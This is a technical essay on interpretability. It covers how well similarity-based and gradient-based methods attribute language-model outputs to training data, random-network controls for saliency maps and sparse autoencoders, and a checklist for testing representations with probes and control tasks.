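The simplest way to attribute a model's output to training examples is to treat similarity between representations as a sign of influence. If a language model gives wrong medical advice, for instance, the method returns the training texts whose representations are closest to that of the answer. The score depends entirely on the representation, so a poor one should harm this method more than other kinds of attribution. Experiments support this, but they also show that a representation that is good for prediction can still be a poor guide to influence.

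### Similarity and gradients

Gradient-based methods start from a counterfactual question: how would the loss on a test input $x$ change if a training example $z$ had more weight in training? Suppose training has found the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss. Giving $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ moves the minimum by about $-\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(z)$, where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The loss on $x$ then changes at the rate

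$$f(x, z) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(x)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z)$$

This is the influence function. A negative value means that training more on $z$ would lower the loss on $x$. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* that the derivation assumes a convex loss and a fully trained model, and that neither assumption holds for modern networks. The Hessian is also too large to compute, so practical methods approximate it and compress the gradients.

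Similarity and influence both multiply a vector for $x$ by a vector for $z$, and in the last layer of a classifier the two are closely related. As with the classifier heads trained on frozen backbones, the gradient of cross-entropy for the last layer's weights is the representation $h$ times the prediction error $p - y$. The inner product of two such gradients is therefore

$$(h_x \cdot h_z)\,\big[(p_x - y_x) \cdot (p_z - y_z)\big]$$

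The first factor is the similarity of the representations. The second measures whether the model errs in the same direction on both examples. Suppose a test input belongs to class 1 of two classes, and the model gives that class a probability of 60 percent. The table compares three invented training examples. A positive product in the last column means a training step on that example would lower the loss on the test input.

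| Training example | Similarity | Class | Probability of its correct class | Gradient product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 99% | 0.008 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 0.20 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 40% | −0.48 |

A and C tie for the highest similarity. The model already classifies A almost perfectly, so another training step on A changes very little. A step on C pushes the test input towards the wrong class. B is the most helpful of the three despite its lower similarity. Even a perfect representation of the inputs would not fix this ranking, because the similarity score leaves out the labels and the model's errors. Representer points include both through the weights on the similarities.

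The two kinds of method often disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* compares 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. The methods use gradients, the model's internal states, external text embeddings or shared words. Methods that used the same source of information agreed moderately on how to rank the training data. Agreement between methods that used different sources was low and depended on the task, but was consistent across models.

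### The linear datamodeling score

Disagreement does not show which method is right, so researchers compare the predictions with models that they actually retrain. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *TRAK* (2023) introduced together with a gradient-based method of the same name. Researchers draw $M$ random subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and record an output $F_x(S_j)$ for the test input, such as the negative loss. The attribution method predicts each subset's effect by adding up its scores for the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the outcomes, averaged over test inputs:

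$$\mathrm{LDS}(x) = \mathrm{Spearman}\Big( \{F_x(S_j)\}_{j=1}^{M},\; \Big\{ \sum_{z \in S_j} s(x,z) \Big\}_{j=1}^{M} \Big)$$

A score of 1 means that the method ranks the subsets perfectly, and a method with no information scores about 0.

Even a perfect method can fall short of 1, because two training runs on the same subset give different models. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out the size of this effect. Let $\lambda$ be the variance that comes from retraining noise, divided by the variance that comes from the choice of subset. With $R$ training runs per subset, an ordinary correlation $\rho$ shrinks to

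$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

and rank correlations shrink in much the same way. They estimated $\lambda$ at 3.43 for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. With one run per subset, the first value cuts the correlation by more than half and the second by about 15 percent. Raw scores from different experiments are therefore hard to compare. Methods tested on the same retrained models lose the same proportion, so their order is more reliable.

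The LDS also has limitations. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that the LDS tests how well sums of individual scores rank the outcomes, and that a rank correlation ignores whether the predicted changes have the right size. Sums also miss interactions between examples. Suppose four training examples contain two facts, each in two copies, and the model needs both facts to answer a question. If each copy of the first fact scores $a$ and each copy of the second scores $b$, a subset with one of each scores $a + b$, while the subsets with two copies of the same fact score $2a$ and $2b$. Since $a + b$ lies between $2a$ and $2b$, no choice of scores can rank the useful subsets above both useless ones.

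### An embedding trained for attribution

Sun and colleagues used the LDS to compare representations directly. Their target model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 100 random subsets of each of four instruction datasets and tested how well different methods ranked the resulting losses.

One method compared the model's own last-layer hidden states, averaged over all tokens. Another used GTE-Small, a general text embedding model with 30 million parameters, trained for tasks such as search and clustering. A third, TF-IDF, counts the words in each text and gives rare words more weight. Among the gradient-based methods, TracIn took inner products of gradients, and LoGra also corrected them with an approximate Hessian.

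The researchers' own method, AirRep, starts from GTE-Small and trains it to predict influence. To produce training data, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples each and measured the loss of each resulting model on separate examples. AirRep then learned to give a higher score to whichever of two subsets had led to the lower loss. They excluded pairs with nearly equal losses, since noise could have determined their order. They trained one version on FLAN, a collection of language tasks, and another on conversations. They kept all evaluation examples out of the training data.

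AirRep also replaces the plain sum over a subset with attention pooling. If $s_i$ is the similarity between the test input and training example $i$, the score of the subset is

$$\sum_i \alpha_i s_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{|s_i|}}{\sum_j e^{|s_j|}}$$

Examples with strong positive or negative similarity therefore count for more. This suits the sparse influence that Sun and colleagues observed, in which a prediction depends on a few training examples and the rest add noise. But the weights depend only on similarity to the test input, so the method still cannot detect when two training examples are redundant. In the example with two facts, a mixed subset's score is a weighted average of the two similarities, which again lies between the scores of the two useless subsets.

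The table gives the LDS multiplied by 100.

| Method | Numbers stored per example | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer hidden states | 896 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 1.89 | 11.94 | 3.86 |
| General embedding (GTE-Small) | 384 | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.14 | 26.80 | 7.65 |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | varies | 2.52 | 7.24 | 5.24 | 24.94 | 9.98 |
| Gradients (TracIn) | 18,432 | 14.75 | 9.21 | 10.75 | 10.60 | 11.33 |
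| Corrected gradients (LoGra) | 18,432 | 19.75 | 12.38 | 14.88 | 26.82 | 18.45 |
| AirRep | 384 | 21.11 | 22.58 | 15.14 | 46.08 | 26.23 |

The hidden states did worse than word counts on every dataset, even though they come from Qwen, the model whose behaviour they are supposed to explain. They contain enough information for Qwen to write text, but the distances between them are weak evidence of which training examples changed its predictions.

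AirRep outperforms GTE-Small because it has a trained encoder and attention pooling. Training the encoder alone, with ordinary averaging over the subset, raised the average score from 7.65 to 19.82. This was about two thirds of the total improvement and enough to match the best gradient method. Combining training with attention pooling raised the score to 26.23, but adding attention pooling to the original GTE-Small or to LoGra made only a marginal difference. The remaining third of the improvement came partly from better embeddings, since Sun and colleagues found that training with attention improved the underlying embeddings too.

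This is strong evidence that the choice of representation limits similarity-based attribution, because the architecture and embedding size stayed the same and only what the encoder had learned to place close together changed. The result is less surprising because AirRep trained on almost exactly the quantity that the LDS measures. It is also weak evidence about the quality of Qwen's own representation, because AirRep's embedding comes from a separate network. The same embedding worked about as well as the best gradient methods for Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters, and it transferred to a LLaMA model with 1 billion. The encoder seems to have learned how training texts affect one another in language models generally.

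Other researchers have trained embeddings to imitate a slower attribution method instead of measured outcomes. *Influcoder* (2026) imitates the rankings of a gradient-based method for language models. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) imitates a method that makes an image generator unlearn examples. This training avoids thousands of fine-tuning runs, but the embedding will probably also learn the errors of the method it imitates.

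### SafeRLHF and the test of matching labels

GTE-Small, a general embedding, scored 26.80 on SafeRLHF, and LoGra scored 26.82. On the other three datasets, GTE-Small averaged 1.27 and LoGra averaged 15.67. SafeRLHF therefore accounts for most of GTE-Small's overall average.

Every response in SafeRLHF has a label, either safe or one of 19 kinds of harm. A subset with more harmful responses probably makes other harmful responses more likely, and harmful texts tend to share topics and vocabulary. This would explain why word counts also scored well, at 24.94. FLAN mixes 66 tasks, and there the type of task may matter more than the topic. A general embedding would place a summary of a football report near a question about football, but a model learning to summarise may gain more from summaries of other subjects.

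A second test supports this explanation. Sun and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring training example had the same label as the test example. GTE-Small's top example had the same safety label 90.6 percent of the time, more often than LoGra's (83.2 percent) or AirRep's (87.2 percent). On FLAN, its top example came from the same task only 50.6 percent of the time, compared with 85.4 percent for LoGra and 86.4 percent for AirRep.

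Matching labels is a poor substitute for measuring influence. On Tulu, a mixture of 12 data sources, GTE-Small and a smaller version of LoGra both matched the source 76.6 percent of the time, but GTE-Small had an LDS of 1.14 and LoGra had 10.16. On SafeRLHF, GTE-Small matched labels more often than AirRep but had a much lower LDS. Like localization for heat maps, label matching scores results well when they look right to a person.

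A method with a low LDS can still select useful training data. Sun and colleagues selected 1,000 training examples for each FLAN task and fine-tuned models on them. GTE-Small's selections gave better models than random ones, despite its LDS of 0.92 on FLAN. The gradient methods did better still, and AirRep roughly matched them. Selection uses only the top of the ranking, whereas the LDS depends on the scores of all the examples in a random subset. This may also be why earlier studies found that similarity could replace gradients in some applications. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* suggests that methods can agree on which of two documents matters more without agreeing on the order of the whole training set.

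### Variance and causal role

Another weakness of similarity comes from how strongly a network represents each feature. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two properties of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Each property had its own output, so both played the same role in the computation, and the networks learned both perfectly.

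Lampinen and colleagues nevertheless found that the easy property explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer's activations than the hard one did. Its share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard property. Training the network on the hard property before the easy one narrowed the gap, but the easy property still explained more of the variance.

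To confirm that the network used both properties, the researchers moved the activations along each property's direction. This flipped the corresponding output for every test item without affecting the other output, unless the change was extremely large. The hard property needed a smaller change because it varied less. When they kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network's outputs were still perfect for the easy property but no better than chance for the hard one.

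Lampinen and colleagues did not test attribution to training examples, so the step from variance to similarity scores is an inference. An invented layer shows how it would work. Let $e$ and $d$ be the easy and hard properties, each either 1 or −1, and let the layer hold $h = (3e, d)$. The easy property accounts for 90 percent of the variance. The similarity of two examples is

$$h \cdot h' = 9\,e e' + d d'$$

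Similarity is 8 between two examples that share only the easy property and −8 between two that share only the hard one. If we used similarity to explain a prediction of the hard property, it would favour examples that match on the easy property, which has no bearing on that prediction. The next layer doesn't have this problem, because it can use the second coordinate alone.

The closest evidence in their study comes from comparing networks by how each one arranged the same inputs. Two networks that each computed the odd-sum property on different inputs looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy properties. Cosine similarity gave much the same result, so adjusting for vector length did not solve the problem.

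In the invented example, rescaling each direction by its variance would change the similarity to $ee' + dd'$, which is zero for both pairs, so the easy property would no longer dominate. The inverse Hessian in the influence function has a similar effect. For a linear layer with squared error, the Hessian is proportional to the average of $hh^\top$, so its inverse shrinks the directions that vary most. Consistent with this, LoGra's correction raised the average LDS from 11.33 to 18.45 compared with TracIn at the same size, but both methods work on gradients. Applying the same rescaling to Qwen's hidden states would show how much of their low score comes from unequal variance.

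### Attribution from untrained networks

If learned representations were essential to every form of training data attribution, an untrained network should give no information about influence. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this with randomly initialised networks, which also serve as a control for other kinds of attribution. They used handwritten digits and photographs of cats and dogs, and judged the scores against models trained on subsets of the data. They also flipped 10 percent of the labels in a set of 1,000 examples and tested whether they could use the scores to find the flipped labels.

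Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all did better than chance on both tests. TRAK did best, and it improved when the researchers averaged its scores over more random networks. Representer points, which rely directly on the similarity of last-layer features, performed close to chance. This might mean that similarity-based methods need a learned representation while gradient-based methods do not, but representer points may do badly on trained networks too.

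The last-layer formula suggests why gradients from an untrained model can work. An untrained classifier gives all classes roughly equal probability, so the error term depends mainly on the labels. It is positive for two examples of the same class and negative for examples of different classes. A random layer also preserves some of the similarity between inputs, since nearly identical images produce nearly identical activations. The product of the error term and the activation similarity is therefore largest for similar-looking examples of the same class, which plausibly help a classifier.

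The same researchers applied TRAK to GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning on WikiText-2. Scores from the model before fine-tuning had an LDS of 0.182, compared with 0.161 after. The gap is small, and in another experiment they report 0.169 for the fine-tuned model. Filtering the training data with either set of scores led to similar losses, both better than with random filtering. This is weaker evidence than the results for random networks, because GPT-2 already had a good representation of English before fine-tuning.

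They also used substitute networks to compute scores for ResNet-9, a small image classifier. A deeper version of ResNet-9 reached an LDS of 0.277, but ResNet-18, which is about the same size with a somewhat different design, reached only 0.099. A tiny ResNet with 1.5 percent of the target's parameters reached 0.212. Training the substitutes to imitate the target made their outputs more similar to the target's but hardly changed the attribution scores. A network's general ability as a classifier is thus a poor guide to how well its gradients predict influence in another network.

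Zhang and colleagues also caution that the LDS measures what happens on average when someone trains a given kind of model on different data. It does not test an attribution for one particular trained model, so a method could be accurate about a single model's history and still score badly.

### Errors in trajectory-based methods

Trajectory-based methods try to describe that history. They take the gradient of a training example at the step when training used it, follow its effect through all later steps, and compare the result with the test gradient at the end. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta_t$, the estimated rise in test loss from leaving $z$ out of step $t^*$ is

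$$\eta_{t^*}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_T, x)^\top \Big[ \prod_{t=t^*+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t) \Big] \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_{t^*}, z)$$

where $\theta_t$ and $H_t$ are the weights and the Hessian at step $t$, and $T$ is the total number of steps. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, checked such estimates against the true effect by repeating the training run with the example left out of that one step.

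Deng and colleagues found that the main mismatch was between the formula and the optimizer. Existing methods assume plain gradient descent, but most modern models are trained with AdamW, which scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. If one weight's gradients are usually around 10 and another's around 0.1, gradient descent moves the first about 100 times as far, while AdamW moves both by similar amounts. The researchers derived a formula for AdamW and compared it with the gradient descent formula on the same training runs. The table gives each formula's rank correlation with the true effects.

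| Model and data | Learning rate | Gradient-descent formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

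Within each row, the network and its representation are the same, so the improvement comes entirely from the formula. For GPT-2, using the correct optimizer in the formula nearly doubled the correlation. Representation quality therefore can't be the only limit on attribution to training examples, though the experiment doesn't show how much it matters for methods that rank by similarity.

Most of the remaining error came from treating the effect of each step as linear. This error grows with the learning rate and accumulates over later steps. Comparisons between learning rates are less clear-cut, because a different rate also produces a different network, but the accumulation over steps can be seen within a single run. In the MNIST runs, the AdamW formula ranked examples from the last few steps almost perfectly and did worse on earlier ones, even though the test gradient came from the same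 final network each time.

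## Attributions and features from untrained networks

The gradients of untrained networks carry some information about which training examples matter. Untrained networks also serve as a random control for other kinds of attribution. If a method or score does equally well on an untrained network, a good result on a trained network is not evidence that the trained network's representation is good. Attributions for the untrained network may still be correct, because it computes a function that they can describe faithfully.

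### Randomization tests for saliency maps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this control for heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The test compares a method's maps for a trained network with its maps for a copy with random weights. If the maps hardly differ, they can't be explaining what the network learned. Several methods with altered backward passes failed this kind of check.

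Later disputes concern how to compare two maps and what a failure means. An invented image of four pixels illustrates both. Two pixels belong to a white stroke and have the value 1, and the other two are black and have the value 0. A trained linear model has the weights (2, −1, 3, 1), and a random one has (−0.5, 1.5, 2, −2). Gradient times input gives

$$(2, -1, 0, 0) \quad \text{and} \quad (-0.5,\; 1.5,\; 0,\; 0)$$

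The cosine similarity of these maps is −0.71, so the method seems to pass. But if the maps show absolute values, as heat maps often do, the similarity is +0.71 and both maps outline the stroke. They look alike because the black pixels contribute nothing to either model's output. Each map is faithful to its own model, so their resemblance does not prove that the method ignores the weights.

Passing the test is also weak evidence. A method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass, because any change in the weights would completely change its map.

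### Watermarks on cats and dogs

The image can also dominate the attribution map of a trained network. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs, using three versions of the data. In the first, 80 percent of the dog photographs and 20 percent of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped to predict the class. In the second, half of each class had it. The third had no watermarks.

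The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random dog above a random cat, was 0.92 on images similar to their training data but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Networks trained on the balanced version scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test data.

Clark and colleagues then divided the average absolute attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. They tried five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45 percent of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had predicted the class during training explained at most 3 percent. The ratio was high even for networks trained without watermarks, and an edge-detection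 filter, which uses no network, produced similar maps.

Clark and colleagues' results weaken a well-known example of attribution succeeding. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) found that layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, and concluded that the network relied on the watermark. Clark and colleagues used the same settings, and their results suggest that the attribution map might have looked much the same if the network had never learned this shortcut.

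Attributions also depend on how brightness is encoded. The watermark received much less attribution when bright pixels had small values instead of large ones. This is expected for methods that multiply by the input. In the four-pixel example, all the credit would move from the stroke to the background if white were 0 and black were 1.

However, the experiment does not show that the maps were unfaithful. Clark and colleagues hold that an important input must carry information about the class, but a network can benefit from using one that does not. Suppose one pixel has the value $a = s + w$, where $s$ is a sign of a dog and $w$ is the brightness of the watermark, and another has the value $b = w$. The best model computes $a - b = s$. The second pixel carries no information about the class on its own, but giving it credit is faithful because the model needs it to cancel the watermark.

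The watermark also affected the networks that weren't trained on watermarked images. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.85 on images where most of the watermarks were on dogs, so some of the attribution to the watermark may reflect a real effect on their output. Because the measure uses absolute values, it can't distinguish a watermark that counts as evidence for "dog" from one that only disturbs the output.

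### Deletion scores in a routing solver

A randomization test can use a faithfulness score instead of comparing maps. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) did this for networks that plan delivery routes. An encoder represents the depot and 50 customers, and a decoder then picks one customer at a time, subject to constraints such as vehicle capacity and delivery times. The paper compared an attention encoder, a graph encoder, and a graph encoder with a mixture-of-experts layer, each with two kinds of decoder.

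The deletion test alters the customer's highest-attribution inputs. It measures how often the network's decision changes and how far the log-probability of the original decision falls. The table gives the results for plain gradients.

| Encoder | Decisions changed, trained | Decisions changed, random weights | Log-probability drop, trained | Log-probability drop, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
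| Attention | 47% | 27% | 6.18 | 0.01 |
| Graph | 49% | 12% | 7.65 | −0.32 |
| Graph with experts | 47% | 14% | 7.28 | −0.40 |

The choice of encoder affected the log-probability more than the choice of attribution method did. When Afifi altered the top three customers, the log-probability fell by an average of 4.1 for the attention encoder, 5.3 for the graph encoder and 5.1 for the graph encoder with experts. Averaged over all the trained networks, gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT differed by at most 0.20 on the same measure. But the share of decisions that changed when Afifi altered the top customer varied by only about two percentage points across both encoders and methods.

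The graph encoders also had better representations by one test. Their representations could be used to recover almost perfectly whether vehicles had to return to the depot, while the attention encoder's could not. This does not establish that better representations made the attributions more faithful.

The deletion score doesn't support this conclusion, because it also measures how strongly the network reacts to any change. Suppose a network chooses between two customers, and its logit for the chosen one is higher by a margin of $\Delta$. The probability of the choice is $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. If altering the top-ranked input moves the margin from 2 to −1, the log-probability falls by

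$$\log \sigma(2) - \log \sigma(-1) = -0.13 + 1.31 = 1.19$$

up to rounding. Now double all the logits. The network makes the same decisions and its inputs have the same ranking, but the margin moves from 4 to −2 and the drop is 2.11. The attribution is no more faithful than before. The decision changes in both cases, which may be why the share of changed decisions varied so little between encoders.

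Sensitivity also complicates the comparison with random weights. If an untrained network's probabilities hardly respond to any customer, even a perfect attribution will produce almost no drop. Afifi reports that training multiplied the share of changed decisions by only 1.7 for the attention encoder, compared with 4.2 and 3.5 for the graph encoders, and infers that part of the attention encoder's saliency comes from its architecture. The untrained attention networks may instead have had smaller margins, so that small changes reversed more decisions. Altering a randomly chosen customer in the same network would show how much of each score comes from sensitivity alone.

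The methods scored similarly but gave different explanations. For the attention encoder, gradients placed about 60 percent of the attribution on capacity and demand, while integrated gradients placed more than 40 percent on delivery times. The deletion test alters a customer as a whole, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Scores for SAE features need a random control for the same reason. A common score uses automatic interpretation. A language model reads texts in which a feature is active and writes a short description of the feature. Then, given texts with some tokens marked, it uses the description to judge whether those tokens activate the feature. If it is usually correct, the feature counts as interpretable.

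In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. For some random versions, they replaced each weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance, and either kept the trained token embeddings or replaced them too. For another, they used the published weights from before training.

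In the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest model the random versions scored lower. The SAEs reconstructed the activations of trained and random models with similar accuracy in many settings. As a further control, Heap and colleagues ran the trained model on embeddings that were fresh noise at every position, so a word never had the same vector twice. Interpretability scores then fell close to chance.

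That control suggests why the random models did so well. A word normally enters the network as the same vector each time, and random weights do not destroy this regularity. In a toy version, let the input be a sparse combination of features, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. After a random layer $W$, the activation is

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

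The directions have changed, but the sparse coefficients $z$ are the same. An SAE that recovers them describes the layer correctly, even though the structure came from the input. Heap and colleagues also found signs that a random network with ReLU units can make its input look sparser than it was. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

Many features of the random models responded to a single word. One of them, in a model with its weights from before training, was active on "papers", and another on "trainers". These are easy to describe, so they score well. To measure the difference from more abstract features, the researchers took the share $p_t$ of a feature's activation that fell on each token $t$ in its strongest examples and computed the entropy:

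$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 2.08. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained model had a noticeable group of features that responded to many tokens and were still easy to describe, and averaging over all features hides this group.

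The overlap in scores may not extend to other models or data. Heap and colleagues cite work by Bricken and colleagues in which automatic interpretation clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. They also cite a study of chess models in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure after training. Many concepts in text have their own word, but a chess concept such as a fork is a relation between pieces, so no single input token represents it.

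### Probing and perturbation in SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applied a wider set of tests to SAEs from one layer of Pythia-1B, before and after the model was trained. The trained model's SAEs scored only slightly higher on automatic interpretation, but clearly higher on sparse probing. In sparse probing, researchers train a probe on the few SAE features that best separate texts with and without a property, such as a profession or a programming language.

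Probes on the model's own activations, without an SAE, were 94 percent accurate for the trained model and 84 percent for the random one. Sparse probing therefore distinguishes the two models, but the evidence for what training added is the ten-point difference. Much of the 94 percent accuracy probably comes from information about which words occur in the text, which a random network can preserve.

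The random model scored higher on a test called targeted probe perturbation. For each of several classes, such as accountant or dentist, the test switches off the features most relevant to that class. The score is high if this lowers the accuracy of the probe for that class but has little effect on the probes for other classes. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing these scores between models, because the random model's probes start from a lower accuracy.

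The random model may score higher on separation because its features are simple and respond to single words. If a feature responds only to "dentist", switching it off lowers one probe's accuracy and barely affects the others. The model's lower starting accuracy does not obviously explain the higher score, since it leaves less room for accuracy to fall. Nobody has tested the single-word explanation, but if it is right, a well-separated dictionary need not come from a model with a rich representation.

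### Frozen dictionaries

The controls of Heap and Karvonen randomize the language model and train the SAE as usual. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the trained language model and restricted what the SAE's dictionary could learn. Their results therefore test whether a score shows that the SAE found good features, but don't measure how good the model's representation is.

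Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with either the encoder or the decoder frozen at random values. In a milder version, they trained the decoder, which holds the feature directions, but required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives results for one type of SAE in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model.

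| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder close to random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The causal editing test copies feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". After a good edit, the model's outputs place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak. The score averages the edit's success at changing the intended fact and at leaving other facts unchanged. On automatic interpretation, the decoder that stayed close to its random start scored 0.88 and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

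Korznikov and colleagues write in their abstract that the restricted dictionaries match fully trained ones, but their significance tests only partly support this. They compared five restricted versions with full training for two types of SAE at three places across two language models, for a total of 30 comparisons per measure. The fully trained SAE scored significantly higher on explained variance in all 30, on sparse probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. Each version had only three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons is weak evidence that the dictionaries are equally good.

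The causal editing scores at two of the three places also do little to show that random features are as good as learned ones. An edit that changed nothing would average about 0.5, from about 0 for the intended fact and 1 for the others. Fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 at those places, and the restricted ones between 0.48 and 0.52, so the test barely worked there for any dictionary.

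Most of the evidence for a match comes from the dictionaries with the milder restriction. Their causal editing scores were never significantly lower than those of fully trained SAEs, whereas full training won 20 of the 24 comparisons with completely frozen parts. But a cosine of 0.8 leaves a lot of room for learning. If $r$ is the random starting direction and $f$ is a true feature direction at right angles to it, the decoder may learn

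$$v = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

This vector has length 1 and a cosine of 0.6 with the true feature. The activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02. A cosine of 0.6 is about 29 times as large. Korznikov and colleagues prove that a restricted direction is extremely unlikely to reach a cosine of 0.8 with any given feature, but a much weaker alignment could still be useful.

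With a stricter limit, a minimum cosine of 0.95, the causal editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the sparse probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. This limit still allows a cosine of up to 0.31 with a perpendicular feature, about 15 times the typical random value. The completely frozen decoder is a cleaner control, and its probing score of 0.692 is the more striking result. Among 73,728 random directions, some will correlate with almost any property in the model's activations.

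A synthetic experiment also supports this criticism of reconstruction, and it doesn't use frozen parts. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known feature directions. On average, 20 directions were active at a time, and some were active much more often than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, mostly the common ones, while a TopK SAE recovered 43 percent.

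This matters for attribution because the credit for a feature depends on its direction. If that direction is not one of the model's own features, the credit can still correctly estimate how removing that part of the activation would change the output. But it would not show that the model uses the concept in the feature's description, even if the description predicts well when the feature is active.

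## How to check a representation before trusting an attribution

Most of the failures described so far are hard to see in the attribution, so anyone relying on one has to test the representation and the method separately. The table lists six checks in the order to run them, because an early failure makes later results hard to interpret. A failed check is a reason to change the layer, the units or the method before going on.

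| Check | What it measures | Stop if | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the question | Whether the attribution addresses the decision someone has to make | No experimental result would count against an answer | Whether any method can answer it |
| 2. Probe for the information, with a control task | Whether a small classifier can read the property from the layer | The probe does about as well on meaningless labels | Whether the rest of the network uses the property |
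| 3. Test the property that this attribution relies on | Spatial content, separability, reconstruction or agreement with retraining | It fails for the tokens, units or examples that get the most credit | Whether the credit is faithful |
| 4. Repeat with other seeds | How much depends on accidents of training | The top attributions change from run to run | Whether the stable ones are right |
| 5. Run a random control | What score arises without learning | An untrained network scores about the same | Whether the attribution is wrong |
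| 6. Intervene on held-out inputs | Whether the top-ranked parts affect the output as predicted | Changing random parts has as much effect | What happens on other kinds of input |

### A question that can have a wrong answer

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers two questions about a model. The first, about recourse, is whether raising an input, such as an applicant's credit score, would raise or lower the model's output. The second, about spurious features, is whether the output changes at all when someone slightly alters an input, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Both are more precise than "What is the model looking at?", which is too vague because almost any heat map seems to answer it.

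The output to attribute also depends on the question. To explain why the model chose one class over another, the right output is the difference between their logits, because a change to the head can alter the map for a single logit without altering any prediction.

### Probes with control tasks

An accurate probe may have memorised the answers instead of reading the property from the layer. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe, which could learn to match the embedding of "walk" to the label "verb" without any information about the word's role in the sentence.

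Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and uses that label wherever the word occurs, so every "walk" might become a pronoun. The labels mean nothing, so success on them should come from the probe's own capacity to memorise. The probe's selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

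$$\text{selectivity} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose a linear probe scores 95 percent on the real labels and 65 percent on the control labels, while an MLP probe scores 96 and 85 percent. The MLP is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is only 11 points against the linear probe's 30, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the layer. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were about as accurate as MLPs and more selective. On the harder task of predicting which words depend on each other grammatically, MLPs were more accurate. Redesigning the MLPs could make them more selective with a small loss of accuracy, but dropout, the most popular way to regularise such probes, often did not help.

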